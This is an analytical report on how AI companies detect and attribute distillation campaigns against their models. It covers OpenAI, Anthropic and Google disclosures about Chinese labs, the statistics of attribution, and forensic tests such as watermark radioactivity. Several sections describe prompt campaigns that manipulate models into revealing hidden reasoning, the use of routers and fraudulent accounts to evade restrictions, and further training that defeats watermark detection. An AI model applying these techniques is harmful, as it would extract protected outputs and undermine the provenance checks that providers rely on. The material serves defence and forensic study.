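Eleven days before Anthropic's first disclosure, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. OpenAI said it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its restrictions, Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. The employees allegedly used third-party routers to hide where requests came from and wrote code to collect the models' outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond.

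The memo attributes the activity to DeepSeek employees, which is about as far as Anthropic went with DeepSeek. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI also described Chinese companies' use of unauthorised resellers, without naming the companies. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had made a similar claim in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI had therefore suspected DeepSeek for a year, which may have made it better at recognising the company's traffic or more likely to mistake other traffic for DeepSeek's.

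Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Gemini normally shows users only a summary. One instruction required the model to think in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from the range of questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk.

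Google did not name a company or country in its account of the campaign, and it attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers "all over the world". Mahmood (2026), in testimony to the same House committee, nonetheless cited this report and included Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms. Wildeford and Bearman likewise wrote that all three companies had published evidence of campaigns by Chinese firms. They concluded that this evidence appeared to meet the legal standard for putting the labs on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Google's evidence can't help meet that standard for any particular lab, because it doesn't identify one.

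### How much several clues are worth together

Anthropic based its "high confidence" on several clues. Forensic scientists can calculate the combined strength of clues using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of finding the clues if one explanation is true, divided by the probability of finding them if a rival explanation is true. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) illustrates it with two urns, one holding 99 red balls and one green, the other 99 green and one red. Drawing a red ball is 99 times as likely from the first urn as from the second, so the ratio is 99. Multiplying the odds before the clue by this ratio gives the odds after it. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) reports that forensic scientists use the method for DNA, glass and voices, and extends it to traces on phones.

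Anthropic has published no probabilities, so every number in this example is invented. A provider has linked 400 accounts and thinks twenty labs are equally likely to be behind them. One is Corvid, the invented lab that employs an engineer called Dana. The odds that Corvid ran the campaign therefore start at 1 to 19. The provider then finds three clues.

| Clue (invented figures) | Probability if Corvid ran the campaign | Probability if someone else did | Likelihood ratio |
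|---|---|---|---|
| A username in the metadata matches Dana's public profile | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Some requests come from Corvid's office network | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| Requests turn to coding just before Corvid launches a coding model | 60% | 20% | 3 |

If the clues are independent, the provider can multiply their ratios to get 600 (20 × 10 × 3). The odds that Corvid was responsible become 600 to 19, a probability of about 97 per cent, which US intelligence analysts would call "almost certain".

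But the username and the office network may have the same innocent cause. Dana could be a customer of the transfer station that supplies the accounts and use it at her desk for her own work. If her username turned up for that reason, finding her office's address too would be no surprise. The provider now estimates that, given the username, the chance of finding the address is 60 per cent if Corvid ran the campaign and 50 per cent if someone else did. The probability of finding both clues is then 24 per cent if Corvid is responsible (40 per cent of 60) and 1 per cent if it isn't (2 per cent of 50). The joint ratio is 24, compared with 200 when the clues were treated as independent.

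*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in criminal investigations, recommends treating related clues as a single event in this way. With the timing clue, the total is 24 × 3 = 72. The odds are 72 to 19 and the probability is 79 per cent, which is only "likely" on the analysts' scale. The evidence is the same as before, but the provider no longer counts Dana twice.

The result also depends on the starting odds. If the provider had begun with 200 equally plausible suspects, perhaps because data vendors and start-ups could also have run the campaign, the same clues would put the probability that Corvid ran it at about 27 per cent.

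The possibility of forgery lowers the probability of guilt further. In the case with twenty labs, the provider allows a 1 per cent chance that, if Corvid is innocent, someone planted both the username and the address through a hacked computer in its office. The two clues would then appear together in about 2 per cent of cases where Corvid is innocent, and the probability of its guilt would fall from 79 per cent to about two in three. More clues from the same computer would hardly help, because whoever controlled it could have planted those too.

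The timing clue's ratio of 3 applies only if the provider already suspected Corvid when it checked the launch date. If it had instead searched twenty labs' announcements for one that fitted the traffic, about four innocent labs would have matched by chance.

Dependence between pieces of evidence can also make a case stronger. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) examines six genetic markers that bear on whether a DNA sample is of Samoan origin. The correct joint ratio was 302, much larger than the product of the markers' separate ratios. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives the more familiar example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story. Each might be lying, but they are unlikely to have invented the same odd details separately.

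Anthropic's accusations would have strong support if a second AI company had found the same researchers behind the same kind of requests in its own logs, without a hint from Anthropic. Anthropic said that industry partners had corroborated some of its February attributions, but it did not say which ones or who had looked first. Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation attempts. If Anthropic had first sent a partner a list of suspicious addresses, a match would mainly show that the same addresses had contacted both companies. The addresses of a transfer station selling both companies' models would do that every day.

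## OpenAI's partial attribution of the July 2026 campaign to Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI became the second American company to publicly link Moonshot to the extraction of its models' outputs. It announced that it had broken up a campaign to obtain its models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer and that providers usually hide. It attributed part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and did not attribute the rest.

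Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July, at low volume. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that followed one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, a news-agency report that stays close to OpenAI's wording, adds that OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had stopped their activity by 28 July. The larger number seems to come from a wider search, so it isn't evidence that the campaign nearly quadrupled in three days.

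OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing hidden reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption, compromising a database or getting direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and published no success rate.

The peak of 16,000 requests was small. At the length per exchange that Interconnects assumed for the February campaigns, those requests would produce 160 to 400 million tokens, at most 2 per cent of the Olmo 3 training set that Interconnects used for comparison. OpenAI did not publish a total for all of July, which could be much larger. Users at the peak averaged only four requests each over two days, so few of them would have stood out by volume, but OpenAI could find them because of what they wrote.

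OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, but did not say how many of the 15,000 users belonged to that cluster. "Associated with" is a loose phrase, like "affiliated with" in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) paraphrased it as "working on behalf of", which goes further because it implies that Moonshot wanted the work done.

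Johnson also noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI told him it was sharing nothing more "for security reasons". OpenAI's claim was more modest than Anthropic's February accusations, but Anthropic had at least listed the kinds of clues behind them.

### One prompt, many possible senders

Anyone who has a copy of a prompt can send it. People post working prompts on forums, and a data vendor might give the same script to several labs. A transfer station could add the same instruction to every customer's request, which would make hundreds of unrelated customers look like one author. Independent security researchers were also testing a related weakness in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July.

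Anthropic's September report contains better evidence that a technique does not identify who used it. Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek using the same method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. It also found that one unnamed lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Sorting this traffic by technique would have grouped Moonshot with DeepSeek and split the unnamed lab's test requests into thousands of groups.

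A search for a rare prompt can still return mostly unrelated users. In an invented case, a provider has 100 million users, and Corvid, the lab from earlier examples, runs 2,000 accounts that all use a certain prompt. Only one in 20,000 other users has tried it, perhaps after seeing it on a forum. The prompt is therefore 20,000 times as common among Corvid's accounts as among everyone else's, which makes it a very strong clue by the likelihood-ratio method. But one in 20,000 of 100 million users is about 5,000, so the provider's search finds about 7,000 users, and fewer than a third of them are Corvid's.

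To separate the 2,000 from the 5,000, the provider needs other evidence, such as payment cards, network addresses or links to staff. OpenAI may have had such evidence for its core cluster. Shared accounts do not always indicate a single actor either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that also develops AI models.

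OpenAI could still act without settling this. It banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and changed its systems so that the method stopped working.

### The peak came after Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, so nothing the operators collected on 24 and 25 July, the two busiest days that OpenAI reported, can have helped to train it. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* nevertheless treated the allegations as raising the possibility that Moonshot had used OpenAI's models to develop K3, and gave the release date in the same sentence.

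The dates do not rule out that Moonshot trained a model on output from OpenAI's models. The low-volume activity from 1 July came before the release, although two weeks is a short time to collect data, train on it and test the result. Moonshot could also have used OpenAI's models in earlier months, or used the July material to train a later model. The White House has separately accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable model, but OpenAI's July traffic has little bearing on that claim.

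Timing supported one of Anthropic's February attributions, because MiniMax's requests matched its product plans. OpenAI reported no such match for Moonshot. A lab that has just released a model and its rivals all have good reason to collect data for their next models.

### When the lab is the intermediary

Anthropic's September report accuses Moonshot of relaying its customers' prompts to Claude, rather than sending prompts of its own. When customers asked Kimi questions, the report says, Moonshot silently forwarded some of them to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That is about 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, which is light use for a single programmer.

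Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. That would give Moonshot a commercial reason for swapping in a more expensive model, unlike the resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested, which appeared to swap in cheaper models to save money.

Anthropic attributed to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. The relayed requests it counted make up slightly more than 1 per cent of that total. Either most of the traffic did not consist of relayed requests, or Moonshot relayed requests on many other days for which Anthropic gave no separate count.

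Suppose Wei, the invented programmer in Hangzhou, stops using his transfer station and pays Moonshot for Kimi. He asks Kimi to repair his warehouse program. Moonshot sends the question to Claude through an account that seems to be in Singapore, shows him the answer and keeps a copy. Anthropic's log has the details of a fraudulent account, a folder with Wei's username and his employer's code. The text of a request sent through a transfer station could lead an investigator to the person responsible for it, but the text of this request leads to a warehouse company that has never tried to use Claude.

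Who counts as the user therefore depends on whether the question is about broken terms or harmful purpose. Moonshot and whoever supplied its accounts broke Anthropic's terms, because they chose Claude and hid that choice. Wei cannot have evaded a restriction on a model he didn't know he was using. But if someone in his position had asked for help with a weapon, the harmful purpose would be that person's, and Moonshot might not have known about it.

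Anthropic described a case in which this distinction matters. It assessed that one relayed user was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. The user loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. It would be accurate to report that Chinese military surveillance data had reached Claude, but wrong to report that the army had got around Anthropic's ban on users in China, because the user had picked a Chinese model and believed that model was answering.

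According to Anthropic, two other labs handled their customers' requests in related ways. DeepSeek selected people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed their requests to Claude. One was an IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude. Its customers never received anything from Claude, but the replayed sessions contained their names, contact details and company data. Counting everyone named in Claude's traffic as a Claude user would therefore wrongly include them.

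Anthropic did not explain how it traced the relay to Moonshot, or how it knew what Kimi's customers saw on their screens. An independent reseller advertising Kimi could have made the switch, though it would have had little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer had paid for. Outsiders can test Anthropic's claim more easily than the February claims, because Kimi's customers have their own copies of the answers. If Anthropic published the dates of the ten-day period, customers could compare the answers they received then with Claude's, much as Zhang and colleagues compared resellers' answers with those of known models. A close match would support the claim independently of Anthropic's log.

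### What providers can learn from one another

OpenAI passed its findings to government information-sharing channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the kinds of information that members exchange under a March 2025 agreement, including potential threat actors, methods of attack and technical indicators. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation.

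Sharing helps most with weaknesses that several companies have in common. OpenAI warned that other systems that let reasoning pass between conversations might face related risks, and a competitor can check its own system for such a flaw without knowing anything about Moonshot. Sharing also helps when a lab moves from one provider to another. Anthropic reported that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese lab, gave up on Fable because of its safeguards against cyber misuse and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they judged less well protected. If the other company had been warned, it would have known what to look for.

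Companies can also share information to link accounts that look unconnected to each company alone. For example, they can share hashed prompts, which are short codes computed from each prompt's text. Two companies with the same code have almost certainly received the same text, and neither has to show the other what a customer wrote. With an ordinary hash, though, changing one character produces an unrelated code, so this method catches only scripts that operators send word for word.

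A match does not show either company who was using the script, and the second company still cannot check how the first linked accounts to an organisation. Both companies named Moonshot in the same month, but this may not be independent confirmation, because OpenAI did not say whether it identified the Moonshot cluster before or after seeing anything from Anthropic.

Cloud partners can supply sign-up, payment and network records that a model's developer may never see. OpenAI worked with third-party providers to disrupt accounts whose activity passed through their services, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI now wants partner-hosted versions of its models to have the same protections as its own tools. If a transfer station opened the accounts, a partner's records can help trace the activity only as far as the station.

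OpenAI's message to the Frontier Model Forum did not make its evidence public. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* describes such exchanges as confidential, which protects customers' data and stops attackers from learning about defences. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats sharing among companies and reporting incidents as separate tools, and warns that confusing them can produce schemes too narrow for meaningful oversight. OpenAI's message was useful to the companies that received it, but that does not mean anyone has reviewed the attribution.

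### How far competition law gets in the way

The Forum's members are competitors, and US competition law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, who testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

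No rule plainly forbids OpenAI from telling Anthropic about a fraudulent account, and Just Security presumes that some sharing is already lawful, but nobody has said how much. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and had issued no guidance on AI security by August 2026. Cautious company lawyers therefore tend to say no, or to take weeks to give an answer that engineers need the same day.

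There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two agencies stated that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies still worried about private lawsuits and state law, so Congress protected such sharing in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Just Security, that law does not cover the current AI risks.

Providers take a greater legal risk when they agree on how to treat a suspect than when they only exchange information about it. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to refuse the same reseller, the reseller could call it a boycott. The complaint might be justified, since a mistake by one provider would then shut the reseller out of most of the market. An agreement to delay new models so that Chinese labs have less to distil would be riskier still. Just Security concedes that such an agreement could resemble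 one to limit output, which courts may condemn without weighing its benefits.

On 23 July 2026, a senator and a representative from each party introduced a bill that would protect both sharing and coordinated delays aimed at addressing listed risks. These include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that poses a significant threat to national security. To rely on the protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Department of Justice before joining a coordinated delay. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers advised the sponsors through the Law Reform Institute.

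Others suspect the companies' motives. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that AI companies cooperate on safety in the same areas where they compete, so a standard meant to stop dangerous models can also block competitors' models. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. His criticism was aimed at agreements to limit AI development and applies less to a list of fraudulent accounts.

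Under the national-security condition, a company would have to connect distillation activity to one of the four named countries to claim protection for sharing information about it. OpenAI had made that connection for its core cluster by September. In late July, when a warning would have been most useful to other providers, thousands of its users were sending similar prompts, but OpenAI has not said whether it knew then that any of them were associated with Moonshot.

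## Kimi K3 and evidence in the trained model

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, during the extraction campaign that OpenAI later linked in part to Moonshot's associates. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Moonshot promised to publish them so that anyone could run the model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 might rival the best American systems. According to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), a million tokens of output cost $15 from K3 and $50 from Fable, Anthropic's most powerful model.

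Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of distilling Fable to develop K3. He wrote "We have information", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026), but gave the public no proof. Quartz (2026) reported that he described an internal Moonshot platform for large-scale distillation. The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reported that the platform allegedly let the company switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The government could have learned this from a provider's logs, an informant or intercepted messages, and each would deserve a different degree of trust.

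Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) noted that Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation as vital to open AI development. His accusation therefore had two parts, that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers and that it obtained those answers covertly.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on the 15th, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Moonshot itself counted 37 days and called that too short, according to the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. The two counts imply different release dates for Fable, but the argument has the same gap with either count, because developers train large models in stages. Pre-training on a vast body of text comes first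 and takes the longest, followed by post-training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Answers from another model often enter during post-training, which a lab may finish in weeks. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable shaped K3 from the start, but Moonshot could still have used its answers near the end.

In the same week, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that K3 was "pretty good" and said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had accused Chinese labs of distillation before, so his caution carries some weight. However, he was talking about OpenAI's models, so his comments don't address the claim about Fable.

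Shen reports that several AI researchers called the US accusations "political" and "reckless", objecting that officials had shown no evidence and that nobody owns copyright in a model's output. Only the first objection bears on whether the distillation happened. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude had clearly contributed to K3 but was far from the whole explanation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, puts Fable at 163 and K3 at 158 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but warns that such scores cannot separate a lab's own engineering from gains due to distillation.

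### Models that name the wrong maker

Soon after the release, a screenshot spread in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a LessWrong post, reports that on 17 July K3 claimed to be Claude in four of ten answers to a direct question about its identity. When the testers repeated the question on 20 July, it answered "Kimi" every time, and they got no Claude answers in 40 further samples. Moonshot had probably corrected the service in between, so investigators need to collect this kind of evidence quickly.

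Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ran a similar study with a Qwen model and a GPT model as controls. He asked each the same kind of questions 48 times, and neither claimed to be Claude. But most of K3's Claude answers came from one phrasing of the question. When Greenblatt wrote the opening words of K3's answer himself, K3 continued with exact version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Real Claude models never describe themselves that way, so K3 can't have learned the label from Claude's introductions. Such labels appear in software logs, which might be a sign of collected Claude traffic, and in technical documentation, which is on the public web.

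Models often give the wrong name for themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a test of 102 models, in which more than a third gave the name of a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, did so in 39 per cent of its answers. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name as ChatGPT for one prompt and DeepSeek for another, but few people would conclude from this that Anthropic had distilled DeepSeek.

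*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* examines how a model comes to identify itself by the wrong name. The study trained open models on several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after removing every example that mentioned an AI model or company. OLMo-3-32B, an open model with no prior training as an assistant, claimed to be Claude in 52.8 per cent of samples after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on answers written by people. Its pre-training text had probably included Claude's name alongside writing in Claude's style, so learning the style also made it more likely to use the name.

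After training on the human answers, the same model claimed to be GPT in 45.5 per cent of samples, so a model can name OpenAI almost half the time even when its last round of training used no AI answers. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. The effect almost disappeared in two of the three models tested when another model rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English. The experiment was small, with one training run per setup and 22 identity questions.

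K3's writing resembles Claude's in some ways and that of OpenAI's models in others. In the first post's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefaced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 88 per cent of responses, K3 in 11 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 never. K3 used long dashes about as often as GPT-5.2, and Sonnet used none. Greenblatt found K3's language about values close to Claude's but its hidden reasoning closer to that of OpenAI's models. The first post's comparison did not include Fable, the model Kratsios named, so the rarity of those phrases in K3's responses is only weak evidence against his claim.

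### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Model forensics, which tests finished models for signs of distillation, began by looking for similarities between texts. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a student model's teacher from a list. They found that shared phrases alone were unreliable evidence, but that students did copy their teachers' preferred grammatical patterns. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also uses these patterns. It takes each candidate teacher's ten most distinctive ones and checks how often they occur in the student's answers to new questions.

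Models can also resemble each other in how they carry out tasks. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) reports that training a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 using software tools raised its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72 on the study's scale. Two models can therefore score 0.59 before one is trained on the other. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the outputs of 32 models with documented histories. This narrowed a distilled model's possible parents to a small family but could not reliably distinguish the exact parent from its close relatives.

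Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead look for a change in the suspect model. A model assigns a probability to any text, and a student should assign a higher probability to its teacher's answers than other models do. This measure fails on its own because some teachers produce text that every model predicts easily. Rawat and colleagues therefore compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself, the reference, and measure how much the probability it assigns to each candidate teacher's answers has risen.

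The researchers trained 24 small student models on answers from three teacher models and kept the 19 that had improved. With the earlier version as a reference, the method identified the right teacher for all 19. Raw probability, the same measure without a reference, rarely did. A teacher's influence was detectable after a student had trained on as few as 32 examples.

In these tests the right teacher was always on the list. An investigator usually has the harder job of deciding whether any listed teacher was involved. When Rawat and colleagues tested this, they detected 13 of the 19 students, but only one of the seven that had learned from a Llama model that does not write out its reasoning. They also removed the true teacher from the list to check whether the test wrongly identified another. It never did when they had set the detection threshold using other students of the same teacher,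 but it did in five of 19 cases when they had set the threshold using different teachers.

They also tried seven public models whose makers had disclosed distilling DeepSeek's R1. The test detected the distillation in six and produced no false positives. But when the investigators used R1's final answers without its reasoning traces, they never identified it.

In tests on models of uncertain origin, the method ranked R1 as the closest match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. Rawat and colleagues call such results preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which is in a dispute with DeepSeek, but the team published its code.

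Moonshot has released K3's weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison (2026), so anyone with enough hardware can calculate the probabilities this kind of test needs. The natural reference would be an earlier Kimi, but K2.5 already claimed to be Claude, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation in February. If an earlier Kimi also learned from Claude, comparing K3 with it would hide part of Claude's influence. An outside investigator would also lack Claude's full reasoning traces. Anthropic has them, so it is best placed to run the test, but doubters would have less reason to accept its result than an outsider's.

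### A worked test

In an invented case, a provider suspects that Corvid, the lab from earlier examples, trained its new coding model on the provider's answers. The *null hypothesis*, which the test is meant to reject, is that Corvid did not.

The provider collects its own model's answers to 200 programming questions and measures how much more probable each answer is under Corvid's new model than under Corvid's previous one. It does the same with answers from another company's model to the same questions, then subtracts the second measurement from the first for each question, so that any general improvement in Corvid's model cancels out. The average of the 200 differences is the *test statistic*, and for Corvid it is 0.12.

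A score above zero proves little, because a model that wasn't trained on the provider's answers may resemble one company's style by chance. The provider therefore calculates the same score for ten control models whose makers can show that they never used its answers. The highest control score is 0.07, so the provider's more exact null hypothesis is that Corvid's true average is no higher than 0.07.

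Corvid's 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary with a new set of questions, is 0.25 ÷ √200, or about 0.0177. Corvid's score is (0.12 − 0.07) ÷ 0.0177, or about 2.8 standard errors above the limit. The *p-value*, the probability of a score at least this high if the true average were 0.07, is about 0.0026, or one in 390, far below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

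But suppose Corvid was one of 20 labs that the provider tested, and the only one with a low p-value. If all 20 were innocent and the provider accused every lab with a p-value below 0.05, it would have a 64 per cent chance of accusing at least one. The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this risk by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Corvid's becomes 0.0026 × 20 = 0.052, just above the cut-off, so the provider shouldn't accuse it on this result. If account records had led the provider to Corvid before any testing, it would have run only one test and needed no correction.

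If the provider asked 800 questions and the averages stayed the same, the p-value would fall to about one in 100 million, and the result would look overwhelming even after correction. However, the limit of 0.07 would still come from just ten control models, and an eleventh innocent model might score 0.12. Asking more questions would not show whether that could happen, because the p-value covers only chance in the choice of questions. Rawat and colleagues' five false accusations came from a related problem, a threshold set on teachers that behaved differently from the one in question.

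The p-value is also not the probability that Corvid is innocent. To estimate that probability, the provider needs a likelihood ratio and the odds of guilt it assigned before the test. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) gives figures for a test that detects marks hidden in documents to reveal who trained on them. In a model with seven billion parameters and marks in 10 per cent of the training data, the test detected the marks 73.4 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 73. If Corvid were one of 20 equally likely labs, a positive result from such a test would raise the probability of its guilt from 5 per cent to 79 per cent.

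### Using randomness as a control

Investigators can avoid much of the trouble with control models if the teacher's developer has left something random in the model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the random order in which a model saw its training examples. Models memorize later examples better, so a suspect built from the same weights should assign those examples higher probability. A model trained independently on the same text should not match the order. Across more than 40 models adapted from known originals, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The test detects copied weights, which distillers of Claude do not have. *Stemma* (2026) also tests for derived models and needs only the suspect's answers, but it assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to evade the test.

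A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's answers. The provider's software combines a secret key with the few preceding words to produce random-looking numbers, then uses them to choose among several plausible next words. Readers notice nothing unusual, but someone with the key can check whether a text matches these choices more often than chance would explain. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the pattern, an effect researchers call *radioactivity*.

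*Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. K3 came out in July, so it can't have learned that watermark, and not finding it in K3's output would prove nothing about whether K3 was trained on Claude's text.

Chang and colleagues at Meta developed a test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They ask the suspect 1,900 questions and use a small separate model to calculate how that small model would have to change to write the same replies. They make the same calculation for the teacher's answers watermarked with its real key and with 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers. They then remove the changes that ordinary models have in common and rank all 1,000 keys by how closely they match the suspect. If the suspect never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more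 likely to rank first than any decoy, so a first-place ranking has a p-value of 0.001.

The researchers trained 1,200 students, of 24 types, on watermarked answers to maths problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their test caught 79 per cent of the students when the watermark was the easiest type to detect and 45 per cent when it was the hardest. The best earlier method caught 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the maths. The results below are for the watermark that is easiest to detect, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

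| What Chang and colleagues did to the students or the test | Students detected |
|---|---|
| Tested on the kind of maths problems they had learned | 100% |
| Compressed the model to 8-bit numbers | 100% |
| Tested on school maths problems instead | 14% |
| Tested on programming questions instead | 5% |
| Trained further on unmarked multilingual maths | 16% |
| Trained further on unmarked general reasoning | 1% |

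Compression did not help hide the watermark, but ordinary further training did, and labs do a lot of it. Further training by reinforcement learning left the students detectable. Mixing in other data also hid the watermark. For the type of watermark that was hardest to detect, detection was no better than chance when watermarked answers made up 10 per cent or less of the training set, but passed 90 per cent once they made up three-quarters.

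An investigator who has the suspect model's weights and the exact answers it trained on can detect the watermark more reliably. *TextSeal* (2026) describes feeding those answers to the model and checking whether the words it predicts next follow the watermark key. This raised detection from 1 per cent to 82 per cent for student models that had further training on general reasoning. A provider that has linked accounts to Corvid has copies of the answers those accounts received. Testing Corvid's model on them would also help check that link, since a failure to find the watermark might mean that the provider had blamed the wrong lab.

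*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark that passed from a teacher model to a student. Control students whose teacher had no watermark still tested positive slightly more often than the intended false positive rate of 1 per cent, and the paper advises investigators to include such students in their controls.

Other designs plant something for a distiller to copy. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) hides a signal in the teacher's choice of words and provides a p-value meant to cap the false-positive rate, a cap tested on 100 marked students and 100 unmarked ones. *Asking Back* (2026) plants conversational habits, such as ending certain answers with a question. In one version, the teacher showed the habit in about 18 per cent of its answers, and two of the student models showed it in about 16 per cent of theirs. A habit doesn't depend on exact wording, so it might survive paraphrasing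 that would destroy a word-level watermark, but a lab that noticed it could delete the questions.

All of these methods assume that the student learned from the teacher's text. A lab could instead train a student only on the teacher's grades. Accounts linked to DeepSeek allegedly collected such grades from Claude. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) addresses this case by putting the mark in the teacher's judgements.

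### What a positive result leaves open

People post watermarked AI answers on the public web, and a lab that scrapes the web for training data will collect some of them. Chang and colleagues' dilution result suggests that a small amount of such text mixed into the training data would not trigger their test. A purchased dataset made up entirely of Claude's answers could trigger it, even if the buyer didn't know where the answers came from.

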